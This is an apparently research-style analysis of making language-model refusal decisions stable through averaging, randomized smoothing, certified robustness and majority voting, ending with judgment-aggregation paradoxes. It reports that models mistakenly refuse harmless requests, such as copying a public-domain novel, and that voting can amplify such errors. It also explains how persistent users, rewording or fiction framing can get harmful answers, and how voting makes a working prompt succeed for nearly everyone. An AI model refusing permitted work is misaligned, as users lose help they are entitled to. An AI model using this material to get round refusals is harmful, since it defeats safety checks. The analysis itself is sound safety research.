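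The last sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no text in common.

Suppose a paraphrasing program turns each of the two requests from the novel example, "Reproduce the first two pages" and "Could you type out the first two pages for me?", into one of ten wordings with equal probability. If both requests lead to the same ten wordings, the distance is 0 and the two users face the same refusal rate. If eight of the ten are shared, the refusal rates differ by at most 0.2. The difference can be smaller. For example, if the model refuses one user's two unshared wordings 90 percent of the time and the other's 50 percent of the time, the refusal rates differ by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

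If the program returns each request unaltered, as in self-consistency, nothing overlaps and the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. More samples make each average more precise but don't bring the refusal rates of 0.9 and 0.5 closer together. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the average of 25 independent answers lies within 0.27 of the mean response at least 95 percent of the time, and the average of 1,000 lies within 0.04.

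Random typos have the same problem, because a rule that misspells one word in twenty will almost never turn the blunt request into a misspelled version of the polite one. At the other extreme, a program that rewrote every version of the request into one standard sentence would reduce the distance to 0. The mean response would then be the same for everyone, with no need to vary the wording.

The answers can still match when the distance is 1. The models that judged lightly edited Reddit posts mostly kept their verdicts without any averaging. That stability came from the models, and the bound does not reflect it because the bound has to hold for every possible model.

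Researchers who want a provable guarantee for text therefore design perturbation rules that give similar sentences overlapping sets of perturbed versions. *SAFER* (2020) replaces each word at random with one from a set of similar words. If two sentences differ in one word, their perturbed versions overlap as much as the replacement sets for the two differing words do. If each set has 50 members and the two sets share 40, the distance is 0.2. If the sentences differ in two such words, the overlap is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the distance rises to 0.36. *SAFER* also notes a trade-off in choosing the rule, which must be random enough to smooth the answers but keep the text close enough to the original that the averaged classifier still behaves like the unaveraged one.

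Hiding words is another way to create overlap. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, use a formula for a rule that keeps *k* of a sentence's *n* words and masks the rest. Suppose someone has changed *d* of the words. The original and the altered sentence give the same masked text whenever the mask hides all *d* changes, so the distance is

Δ = 1 − C(*n* − *d*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *n*. This calculation holds if the gaps stay blank, or if whatever fills them depends only on the remaining words.

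If the rule keeps 20 words of a 40-word question, changing one word gives a distance of 0.5, and changing two gives 0.76. If it keeps only four words, one change gives 0.1 and five give 0.43. With two possible answers, a 95 percent majority would then survive any five changes, since 0.95 − 0.43 is still above one half. When the rule keeps 20 words, the same majority isn't guaranteed to survive even one change. The drawback of the stronger guarantee is that the model has to answer a 40-word question after seeing only four of its words.

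### Randomized smoothing

The best-known guarantee of this kind comes from image recognition, where an attacker can often change a program's label for a picture by altering the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random Gaussian noise to every pixel, classify many noisy copies of the picture, and return the most common label. Suppose there are two labels, and let *s* be the share of noisy copies that get the winning one. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, no alteration smaller than

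*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*s*)

can change the smoothed label. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. *R* is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, a winning share of 0.7 gives a radius of 0.26, a share of 0.9 gives 0.64 and a share of 0.99 gives 1.16. On the scale that Cohen and colleagues use, a radius of 1 allows an attacker to change a single pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by about 3 percent of their range each.

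The noisy copies form a round cloud around the picture, and altering the picture shifts the whole cloud. The proof considers every classifier that gives the winning label to a share *s* of the original cloud. The worst case is a classifier that separates the two labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. An alteration of size *d* reduces that classifier's winning share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*s*) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *d* is below σΦ⁻¹(*s*). The proof assumes nothing about the classifier beyond *s*, and Cohen and colleagues show that no larger radius can be guaranteed without assuming more.

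The total variation bound also applies here, since the two clouds overlap, but it gives a weaker result. For a winning share of 0.9, it certifies a radius of 1.05σ, while the formula certifies 1.28σ. As the share approaches 1, the radius from the total variation bound stays below 1.35σ, while the radius from the formula grows without limit. The formula does better because it uses the fact that hardly any of the cloud gets the losing label to begin with.

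On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 labeled 49 percent of pictures correctly with a guarantee of at least that radius. For a radius of 3, the best one did so for 12 percent. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognize, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67 to 44 percent between those two settings. Smoothing also doesn't always make a classifier more stable. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the original classifier divides the pictures with a flat boundary, the smoothed version is identical to it.

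### Why text is harder

The same method doesn't carry over to wording. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) explains that the basic obstacle is that text is discrete. A program can make a pixel 3 percent brighter, but it can't make a 3 percent change to a word like "reproduce".

The formula for the radius also fails when the input is discrete. The proof compares how likely each noisy copy is before and after the alteration. With Gaussian noise, this ratio changes smoothly, so the boundary of the worst classifier can be placed exactly where the winning share is *s*. With text, many perturbed sentences share the same ratio. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that the worst case may then have to split such a group, counting only a fraction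 of it towards the winning answer. Finding the worst case means sorting the possible sentences by ratio and adding them group by group until their total probability reaches *s*, which doesn't yield a simple formula like σΦ⁻¹(*s*).

A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. A program could add Gaussian noise to those numbers. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) mention this option in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, but they apply noise only to the image that accompanies a prompt and leave changes to characters and words for future work. A company that rents a model usually can't access the embeddings. Even with access, a radius in embedding space would be hard to interpret, since nothing ensures that two phrasings of the same request lie close together.

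Smoothing, like voting, works only on answers that fall into distinct kinds, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and Seferis and colleagues use a second model to sort them. If that model mislabels a known share *e* of each kind, with *e* below one half, and gives a share *q* of all answers a particular label, then the share that truly belongs under that label is (*q* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). With *q* at 0.8 and *e* at 0.1, the true share is 0.875. Sorting errors move the measured share towards one half, so ignoring them makes the certificate too cautious, which is the safe direction. Another obstacle is that the standard analysis requires 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each input, though Seferis and colleagues argue that a hundredth or a thousandth of that is enough with little loss.

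A deeper problem with text certificates is that they measure changes by counting words. Wang and colleagues count replaced words in a sentence of fixed length. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes words or word fragments at random and certifies against insertions and deletions as well. The two requests for the novel's opening pages ask for the same thing but are six word edits apart, while changing "legal" to "illegal" is a single edit. A certificate for one changed word therefore covers some changes that should alter the answer, and a certificate would have to cover at least six to include an ordinary polite rephrasing. A large certified radius would also rule out much of the sensitivity to meaning that models showed in the clinical dilemmas of Chandak and colleagues.

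### From an average to a decision

All of these bounds limit changes in an average, but a chatbot has to either refuse or help. If it decides by comparing the average to a threshold, it can treat two requests differently however close their averages are, because the threshold can fall between them. For example, if two wordings of a request have refusal rates of 0.505 and 0.495, a chatbot that refuses when the rate is above 0.5 will refuse the first and help with the second.

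Changing the threshold only changes which requests are too close to it to get a useful guarantee. Delattre and colleagues give the certified radius for any threshold τ under Gaussian noise, σ(Φ⁻¹(*s*) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), and use low thresholds to protect the label "unsafe". A request refused 70 percent of the time has a radius of 0.52σ with the threshold at 0.5 and 1.37σ with the threshold at 0.2. But a request refused 21 percent of the time, which a majority vote would reliably have let through, is now just above the lower threshold.

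*Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) responds by letting the system return more than one answer. The usual rule, argmax, returns the option with the highest score. The inflated argmax also returns options that come close. An option has a clear lead if its score exceeds every other score by at least ε/√2. The inflated argmax returns every option that would have a clear lead after some shift of the scores by a distance of less than ε. If two sets of scores lie less than ε apart, their lists of returned options always share at least one option.

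With two options, the rule returns both whenever their shares differ by less than ε/√2. Suppose an overlap argument has shown that the refusal rates for two wordings differ by less than 0.1. If ε is about 0.14, the system returns only "refuse" when the refusal rate is 0.55 or above, only "help" when it is 0.45 or below, and both in between. Two wordings whose rates differ by less than 0.1 then can't get only "refuse" for one and only "help" for the other. By the same reasoning, if the system returns both options when the refusal rate is between 0.4 and 0.6, at most six of the 40 possible deletions of a retrieved passage can change the output from only "refuse" to only "help".

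Soloff and colleagues tested the rule on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. They trained an image classifier on 60,000 pictures, removed one training picture at a time, 500 times in all, and counted how often the new answer for a test picture shared no labels with the old one. The table gives this rate for the least stable of 10,000 test pictures, and how often the system returned only the correct label.

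| Method | Complete changes of answer, worst test picture | Correct label alone |
|---|---|---|
| One model, argmax | 100% | 87.9% |
| One model, inflated argmax | 100% | 87.3% |
| Bagged models, argmax | 96.6% | 89.3% |
| Bagged models, inflated argmax | 0% | 88.6% |

Neither bagging nor the inflated argmax was enough alone. Bagging made large changes in the answer much rarer across the test set, but some pictures remained close to a tie, and removing almost any training picture changed their label. Using both methods eliminated these changes and still returned a single label for nearly every picture, averaging 1.018 labels per picture. Soloff and colleagues also prove that no other rule with the same guarantee returns a single option more often, if it treats all options alike and always includes the top one.

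This success depends on a lenient definition of stability. Going from "refuse" to "refuse or help" does not count as a change, because the two answers have an option in common. A rule that always returned every option would be perfectly stable by this definition but useless. And if the chatbot has to pick whichever of the two returned options has the larger share, its answer again jumps at 0.5.

### Stable and wrong

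A model that refuses every request meets every guarantee in this theory without any averaging. Deleting a retrieved passage never changes its answer, so it is stable with ε and δ both equal to 0. Its mean response is 1 (refuse) for every wording, even when the perturbation distributions have no text in common. It gives the same answer for every noisy copy of an accompanying image, so the certified radius is infinite. The inflated argmax always returns "refuse" alone. But when the request concerns a novel that anyone may copy, the model's squared error is 1, the largest possible.

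A less extreme model can be more stable where it is wrong than where it is right. Suppose a user photographs a book's cover and asks for the first two pages. The system makes copies of the photograph with Gaussian noise added, as Seferis and colleagues do. The model refuses for 70 percent of the copies when the book is in copyright, and for 99 percent when it is an old novel that anyone may copy. The correct refusal has a certified radius of 0.52σ, and the mistaken one 2.33σ.

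## When does voting strengthen a disposition, and when an error?

A majority vote makes a model's more common answer even more common. If the model usually refuses a request, a majority vote produces a refusal even more often, whether the request is dangerous or harmless. The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on collective decisions. His theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that jurors vote independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. A larger jury is then more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows.

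### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose a model refuses a request with probability *r*, independently each time, and otherwise helps. A system collects *n* answers, where *n* is odd to rule out ties, and refuses if more than half of them are refusals. The probability that it refuses is

*V*ₙ(*r*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *r*ᵏ(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

Each term is the probability of exactly *k* refusals. For eleven answers, the sum runs from six refusals to eleven.

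| Chance that one answer is a refusal | Vote of 3 refuses | Vote of 11 refuses | Vote of 25 refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% | 98% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% | 69% |
| 45% | 43% | 37% | 31% |
| 30% | 22% | 8% | 2% |

To see why one half is the dividing line, add two more answers to a vote of *n*. They can change the result only if the first *n* answers were one vote away from the opposite result. Either help leads by one and both new answers are refusals, or refusal leads by one and both new answers are help. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

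*V*ₙ₊₂(*r*) − *V*ₙ(*r*) = C(*n*, (*n* + 1)/2) · [*r*(1 − *r*)]^((*n*+1)/2) · (2*r* − 1).

Everything before the last factor is positive, so extra votes raise the refusal rate when *r* is above one half and lower it when *r* is below. The formula does not depend on whether refusing is correct, so if the request is harmless, the 92 percent in the table is the chance of a mistaken refusal.

Majority voting requires many more votes when *r*, the probability that a single vote goes to the more common answer, is close to one half. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that, with *n* votes, the less common answer wins with probability at most exp(−2*n*(*r* − ½)²). By this bound, 87 votes are enough to bring that probability below one in a thousand when *r* is 0.7, but about 1,400 are needed when *r* is 0.55.

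Condorcet's theorem also needs a right answer that is independent of the vote, and for moral questions somebody may have to supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a standard constructed by a society would do, as long as the society settled on it before the vote. By the same reasoning, a developer's written policy on refusals could be the standard for a chatbot. If the standard were instead the majority of the chatbot's own answers, the majority would be right by definition. This is a problem for any method that trains a model on the winners of its own votes.

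### From one prompt to many

A deployed system receives many prompts, and the model's disposition varies from one to the next. Suppose all the prompts are harmful, so the model should refuse every one. For 80 percent of them, it refuses each with probability 0.9, and for the other 20 percent, it refuses each with probability 0.3.

| Votes per prompt | Refusal rate, better-handled prompts | Refusal rate, failing fifth | Refusal rate overall |
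|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 7.8% | 81.5% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 1.7% | 80.3% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

The overall rate rises by less than five points and then falls back. A few votes quickly fix the prompts the model handles better, and after about five votes those prompts have little room to improve, while results on the fifth of prompts where the model fails keep getting worse.

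Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found the same rise and fall in factual accuracy. They gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions, including 500 claims to fact-check, and took votes of up to 1,000 answers. They call a question easy if an infinitely large vote would get it right and hard otherwise. The model judged one easy claim correctly 67 percent of the time. It judged a hard one correctly 34 percent of the time and gave the same wrong answer 56 percent of the time, so large votes on that claim were almost always wrong.

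Their experiments say nothing directly about refusals, but the arithmetic carries over because it uses only the probabilities. Chen and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of votes when there are two answers and two levels of difficulty. For the mixture in the table, it gives 4.9. (Their printed theorem on when the curve rises and then falls has an inequality reversed, and would predict a steady rise here. The formula for the gain from two extra votes gives the correct shape.)

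Without voting, a model's overall refusal rate is the average of its refusal probabilities across prompts. With a very large vote, it is the share of prompts whose refusal probability is above one half, which can easily be lower. If a model always refuses 70 percent of harmful prompts and refuses the other 30 percent with probability 0.4, a very large vote lowers its overall refusal rate from 82 percent to 70 percent. Voting would make this model less safe on average, even though its disposition to refuse is perfect on most harmful prompts.

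How much this matters depends on how many prompts are near the threshold. In Larsen's data on small models, most were not. One reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common label among its twenty replies for 92.5 percent of the harmful prompts, three replies matched it for 95.1 percent, and ten for 97.8 percent. For most prompts, then, a vote would usually give the same label as a single reply.

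### Risk to one user and to a deployment

The effect on risk also depends on how people use the system. Suppose a user keeps resending a harmful prompt that the model refuses 90 percent of the time. Without voting, five tries give a 41 percent chance of at least one harmful answer. If each reply is instead chosen by majority vote over eleven samples, the chance falls to about 0.15 percent. This is the best case for voting, since it removes nearly all of the rare lapses that a persistent user would otherwise find.

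But a persistent user also tries prompts that the model handles badly. For the 454 combinations of model and prompt in which at least one of twenty replies fully complied, Larsen calculated how many tries a user should expect to need. The median was two, so in roughly half of these cases the model complied about half the time or more. A majority vote would offer no protection in those cases, and would often turn a request that sometimes works into one that nearly always does. In the other half, voting would block most of the harmful replies. Larsen recommends voting for high-stakes decisions but did not test it, so these effects are inferred from how often single replies complied.

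Suppose 1,000 people using a deployed model each send a different prompt from the 80/20 mixture. With one answer per prompt, the model gives about 220 harmful replies, 80 of them to prompts it usually refuses. With 25 votes per prompt, the total drops only slightly, to about 197, but the failures become predictable because almost all of them come from the fifth of prompts that the model usually fails on. Someone who finds a prompt that works can share it, and it will work for almost everyone. Testers benefit too, since one test of a failing prompt exposes the problem 98 percent of the time with voting and 70 percent without it, though they still have to think of the prompt.

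When a single leak does most of the damage, as with instructions that anyone can copy, the chance of at least one leak matters more than the average. If 100 people send the same prompt and the model refuses it with probability 0.9, somebody will almost certainly get a harmful answer. Taking a majority vote over eleven samples for each person reduces that chance to about 3 percent. If the refusal probability is 0.7, however, even 25 votes leave an 83 percent chance of at least one leak, although the risk from any one person is small.

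### When the votes share a cause

All of these calculations treat the votes on a given prompt as independent, which is reasonable for repeated sampling because the system draws each answer separately in a new conversation. But every draw uses the same weights and the same prompt, which can push all the answers the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about juries. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar misleads all of them. A prompt that disguises a harmful request as fiction can similarly mislead a model every time it answers.

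Let *S* stand for everything that the votes have in common, and let *p*(*S*) be the probability that a single vote is right given *S*. Suppose the votes are independent once *S* is fixed, and that *p*(*S*) is never exactly one half. Then, as the number of votes grows,

P(majority is wrong) → P(*p*(*S*) < ½).

To prove this, first fix *S*. By the law of large numbers, the share of right votes approaches *p*(*S*). The probability that the majority is wrong therefore goes to 0 if *p*(*S*) is above one half and to 1 if it is below. Averaged over the possible values of *S*, the probability of error approaches the probability that *p*(*S*) is below one half. Aksu proves the result in this form. If *p*(*S*) can equal exactly one half, half the probability of that case adds to the error.

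The mixed-prompt example is a case of this theorem in which *S* is the prompt. A fifth of the time, the prompt makes each vote less than 50 percent likely to be correct, so the majority's error rate approaches 20 percent as the number of votes grows.

Whether votes share a cause depends partly on the system's design. Suppose half of users phrase a harmful request in a way the model refuses with probability 0.9, and half in a way it refuses with probability 0.3. If the system samples many votes on each user's own text, the wording is a shared cause, and a large majority vote will almost always refuse the first half and comply with the second. If it instead picks one of the two wordings at random for each vote, the wording becomes independent noise. Each vote is then a refusal with probability 0.6, so a large majority vote will almost always refuse, whichever wording the user chose.

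Voting over mixed wordings can also do harm. Suppose the model should refuse a request, and half of the users word it in a way that gets refused with probability 0.7, while the other half use a wording that gets refused with probability 0.1. A large vote on each user's own text fails half of the users, but a vote over both wordings fails all of them, because the average refusal probability is 0.4. Mixing wordings also doesn't help if training has left the model with a refusal probability below one half across a whole topic, because every paraphrase then has the same problem.

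The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between voters' independence and their competence. Votes are plausibly independent given *S* only if *S* includes nearly everything that influences the voters. But the more *S* includes, the more likely it is that some values of *S* are misleading and make each voter less than 50% likely to be right. For example, a language model's answers are close to independent given the exact prompt, so Condorcet's optimistic conclusion requires the model to be right more often than not on every prompt, not just on average.

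### How many votes is a vote worth?

Correlation also makes the vote share less precise. Let *p* be the overall probability that a vote is right and let γ be the correlation between any two votes. The variance of the share of right votes is

*p*(1 − *p*) · [1 + (*n* − 1)γ] / *n*.

For *m* independent votes, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent votes that would be equally precise:

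*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ).

With γ at 0.5, 25 votes are equivalent to 25/13, or about two, independent votes. The effective number never exceeds 1/γ, however many votes there are. In the 80/20 mixture, γ is about 0.34, so even a million votes are equivalent to no more than three independent ones. Measured correlations between separate models can be that high too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reported that a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

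The effective sample size describes how much the vote share scatters, and it is easy to read too much into it. Consider two models that are each right 80 percent of the time overall:

- The first is right with probability 0.6 on half of the prompts and is always right on the other half.
- The second is right with probability 0.9 on 80 percent of the prompts and 0.4 on the rest.

In both cases γ is 0.25, so any number of votes is worth at most four independent ones. Yet a large vote eventually corrects every error of the first model, because that model's probability of answering correctly does not fall below one half on any prompt. The second model remains wrong on a fifth of its prompts, however large the vote. Correlation slows the improvement from voting in both cases, but permanently limits it only in the second. Judging whether a large vote is safe therefore requires estimating the model's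 disposition on each prompt.

### More than two answers

With more than two kinds of answer, an answer can win without a majority. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove that a large vote settles on the single most probable answer. If that answer has probability *p*₁ and the others have probabilities *p*ₖ, it wins a vote of *N* answers with probability at least

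1 − Σ exp(−*N*(√*p*₁ − √*p*ₖ)²).

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 30 percent of the time, always with the same stock sentence. The other 70 percent of its answers are harmful and come in seven equally common forms. Whether refusal wins a vote among these answers depends on how the system groups them. If it counts each form separately, refusal leads each rival by 30 percent to 10, and the bound gives refusal at least a 96 percent chance of winning a vote of 100. If it counts all the harmful answers as one kind, they lead by 70 percent to 30, and another bound from Nguyen and colleagues puts refusal's chance of winning below 1 in 4,000.

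In this example, harmful answers win once a single category of them exceeds 30 percent. Merging three of the seven forms produces a tie with refusal, and merging four passes the threshold. So the result can change if whoever sorts the answers treats two sets of instructions as variants of one method.

Counting each distinct answer separately will probably tend to favor refusal in practice, since refusals are often formulaic and helpful answers vary with the details. If 70 percent of the model's answers to a harmless request are useful but split evenly among seven versions, and the other 30 percent are the same refusal, the system will refuse. This has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for refusal below one half, except that nobody has chosen the threshold or can easily say what it is. If the decision is whether to refuse or help, it makes more sense to sort the answers into those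 two kinds first, and to choose among the helpful answers only if they outnumber the refusals.

Partial answers make even that difficult, as they did for the copyrighted passage. Another request in Larsen's study drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. Partial answers win if they are counted separately, refusal wins 12 to 8 if they count as refusals, and help wins 17 to 3 if they count as help.

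Which model sorts the replies also matters. Larsen had two models label the same replies. Of the 30,453 replies that Llama 3.1 70B labeled as refusals, Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 1,580 as partial answers and 940 as full answers. The two models agreed on 89 percent of all replies, but disagreements on borderline replies could easily decide a close vote.

In reasoning tasks, a program can often sort responses by extracting the final answer from each. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) vote this way in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, but not on programming tasks, because they have no efficient way to judge whether two programs are equivalent. For questions of value, someone has to decide at the extraction step which differences between answers matter.

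### Voting and temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 seems to achieve the same result with less computation. The model then always picks the most probable next token (a word or a fragment of one), so one call should give a repeatable answer. For any given text, the system either always refuses or always helps, which is also true of a very large vote.

In practice the repeatability is imperfect, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave different replies to identical requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially serious in reasoning models, where a tiny rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different answer. Still, most of the sampling noise goes away. In Larsen's study, one reply from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0 had the same label as the majority of five replies for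 98.7 percent of prompts, compared with 90.3 percent at temperature 1.0.

At temperature 0, the answer still depends on the exact wording of the prompt. A user gains little by resending the same prompt but may well get a different verdict by rewording it. Voting over answers to a single fixed wording has the same weakness.

The two methods can also give different results for the same prompt. Suppose a model starts its reply with "I" 40 percent of the time, "Sure" 35 percent and "Here" 25 percent. It always refuses after "I" and always helps after the other two. At temperature 0, it starts with "I" and refuses every time. A majority vote over many samples would result in helping, because the model helps in 60 percent of its replies.

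Searching for the most probable complete answer would not remove this gap. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that choosing the most likely next token does not generally produce the most likely whole text. But even the most likely whole text can give the less common verdict. In the stock refusal example, the refusal is the most probable single text at 30 percent, but 70 percent of the answers are harmful.

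This difference is the reason self-consistency works. Many chains of reasoning can lead to the same final answer, and a vote adds up their probabilities, whereas temperature 0 follows one chain. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy with PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022. It solved 56.5 percent of a set of grade-school math problems at temperature 0 and 74.4 percent with a vote among 40 sampled answers, so the two methods must have given different answers to at least 17.9 percent of the problems. They probably differ much less often on the moral verdicts of current frontier models, since those models rarely change their verdict when asked again.

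A designer can combine the methods by taking one temperature-zero answer for each of several wordings and then taking a majority vote. Each wording gets one vote, however narrow the model's preference. Suppose the model refuses six wordings of a request with probability 0.6 and four others with probability 0.1, and that temperature 0 returns the more common verdict each time. The combined method then refuses, by six votes to four. But the average refusal probability over the ten wordings is 0.4, so a large vote among answers sampled evenly across them would favor helping with the request. As in an election by districts, the combined method can choose the verdict that has less support overall.

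## Does the aggregated model still have the same values?

Aggregation doesn't change a model's weights, so if its values are whatever the weights encode, aggregation can't change them. But users see only the answers, which aggregation is meant to change. Aggregation could change three things: the mean response, the modal answer to each question, and the ordering or set of principles that the answers to related questions jointly express.

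| | Averaging | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Kept | Kept |
| Mean response | Kept, if the system outputs the average itself | Changes, unless it is 0, ½ or 1 (with two kinds of answer) |
| Modal answer | Kept, if there are two kinds of answer and the cut-off is one half | Kept, if one answer is the most probable and there are enough votes |
| Ordering or principles | Always gives a ranking, but linked quantities may not fit together | Can give contradictions and cycles |

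### Keeping the mean response

Averaging preserves the model's mean response over the perturbation distribution, but it can change the response to the particular text a user writes. In the novel example, the model refuses the blunt request 90 percent of the time and the polite one 50 percent. A rule that samples both wordings equally often gives both users a score of 0.7. If the chatbot then refuses with probability 0.7, it refuses the polite user more often than before and the blunt user less often. The overall refusal rate can also change. If four in five users write politely, aggregation raises it from 58 percent to 70 percent.

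There is a stricter limit when the chatbot has to either refuse or help. Let *A* be 1 for a refusal and 0 for help, and let *m* be the average of *A* over all wordings and samples. Since *A*² = *A*, the variance is

E[*A*²] − *m*² = *m* − *m*² = *m*(1 − *m*).

The variance depends only on the refusal rate, so at a rate of 0.7 it is 0.21 however the system reaches its decisions. For the model alone, 0.17 of this was sampling noise and 0.04 came from the wording. If a chatbot randomly rewords each request before answering, the wording effect disappears, but all 0.21 is then sampling noise.

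For refuse-or-help decisions, a system can reduce the total variation only by moving the refusal rate towards 0 or 1, which changes the mean response. A vote of 25 over the mixed wordings raises the rate to 98 percent and cuts the variance to about 0.02. Numerical ratings don't have this problem, because an average rating can take intermediate values.

### What does a 60–40 split mean?

Suppose a model refuses a request 60 percent of the time. A majority vote over 25 samples raises the refusal rate to 85 percent, and a vote over 101 samples raises it to 98 percent. Voting preserves the model's most common answer, but it turns a model that was hesitant to refuse into one that refuses almost every time.

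This loses little if the 40 percent was noise around a single view. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) models choices this way. It treats the utility of each option, meaning how much the model values it, as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the draws are independent, the probability of choosing option *A* over option *B* is

Φ((μ(*A*) − μ(*B*)) / √(σ²(*A*) + σ²(*B*))),

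where Φ is the normal distribution function. A 60 percent share means that refusing leads by about a quarter of the combined standard deviation. A large vote reveals which option has the higher mean.

The best argument for treating the split as noise is that its size depends on the temperature setting. If a one-token answer splits 60–40 at temperature 1, it will split about 69–31 at temperature 0.5 and 55–45 at temperature 2. It would be strange to say that an engineer who lowers the temperature has made the model more certain about ethics. Which answer is more common stays the same at every setting, so it is a better candidate for the model's view than the exact split. (This is only guaranteed for one-token answers.)

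Even if the split is noise, a vote hides how strongly the model prefers the winning option. In the utility model, an option chosen 99 percent of the time has a lead about nine times as large as one chosen 60 percent of the time.

The split might instead reflect real uncertainty, or a range of defensible views. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, physicians often disagreed about the clinical dilemmas. A patient who sees several doctors may well hear both recommendations, but a chatbot that takes a vote over many sampled answers gives every patient the same one. If a model learned from people who disagree, its mixed answers may accurately reflect their disagreement, and a vote would remove the minority view.

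Ajayi and colleagues make a similar argument about incoherent choices, but their evidence is weak. They suggest that the failures cluster in religion and personal freedom because the training texts disagree there, and argue that noise would have spread evenly across subjects. But after discarding flawed ladders, they had only one about religion and three about personal freedom, compared with four about life and species. Noise also needn't spread evenly, since in the utility model choices flip most often when two options are almost equally valuable.

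The clinical study also provides some evidence against this reading, because the variation in the models' answers did not track the physicians' disagreement. In addition, a user who asks once sees only a refusal or an answer, not a 60–40 split. A system that sampled many answers and reported how often each came up would therefore express more uncertainty than the model does alone, while one that reported only the most common answer would hide that uncertainty.

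Zhang and colleagues object to summarizing a model by its mean because this discards the spread of its answers. In their own comparison of models with national populations, however, differences in means made up about 92 percent of the squared distance between models and people.

### Consistent answers with an inconsistent majority

Values also include principles that connect one judgment to another, and the result of a vote can violate those principles even when every set of answers being combined follows them. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) studies this problem for courts and committees. The same can happen when a system words one request three ways, asks the model about the risk, the rule and the verdict each time, and takes a separate vote on each question.

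| | "This risks serious harm" | "If so, refuse" | "Refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to wording A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answers to wording B | Yes | No | No |
| Answers to wording C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The model's answers within each wording are consistent with one another, but the majority answers are not. The majority answers are that the request risks serious harm, that the chatbot should refuse if it does, and that the chatbot should not refuse. This is known as the discursive dilemma. If the three patterns of answers are equally common, each majority approaches two thirds as the number of votes grows, so adding votes makes the contradiction more certain.

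The problem isn't specific to majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no rule can always give a complete and consistent set of judgments, including everything that follows from them, if it meets three conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individually consistent answers.
- It gives every voter equal weight.
- It treats every statement by the same standard, looking only at the votes on that statement.

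The vote shares of 67, 67 and 33 percent are coherent as probabilities for the three statements. The contradiction appears when the system turns each share into a yes or a no.

Averages can still conflict when one quantity is the product of two others. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the example of experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Expected harm, the chance of harm multiplied by its severity, has the same structure. Suppose the model estimates a 20 percent chance of harm with a severity of 9 under one wording, and a 90 percent chance with a severity of 2 under another. The expected harm is 1.8 in both cases, but the average chance is 55 percent and the average severity is 5.5, which multiply to about 3. A system that refuses when expected harm exceeds 2.5 would refuse if it averaged chance and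 severity separately, but help if it averaged the two expected harms.

Contradictory majorities can also be a useful warning. Dietrich and List prove that if independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong on every statement, the chance of inconsistent majorities approaches zero as the number of votes grows, because the majorities approach the truth, which is consistent. If a contradiction persists in a very large vote, and each statement has a right answer, the model must be wrong more often than right about at least one of them.

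### Voting on reasons or on verdicts

Premise-based voting is one way to avoid the contradiction. The system votes on the risk and on the rule, then derives the verdict from those results by logic. In the example it refuses, which is consistent with its reasons but goes against the majority vote on the verdict.

Premise-based voting can even overrule a unanimous verdict. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a workplace safety device. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition gets two of the three votes, so premise-based voting approves the sacrifice. A chatbot that worked this way could refuse a request that the model would help with under every wording.

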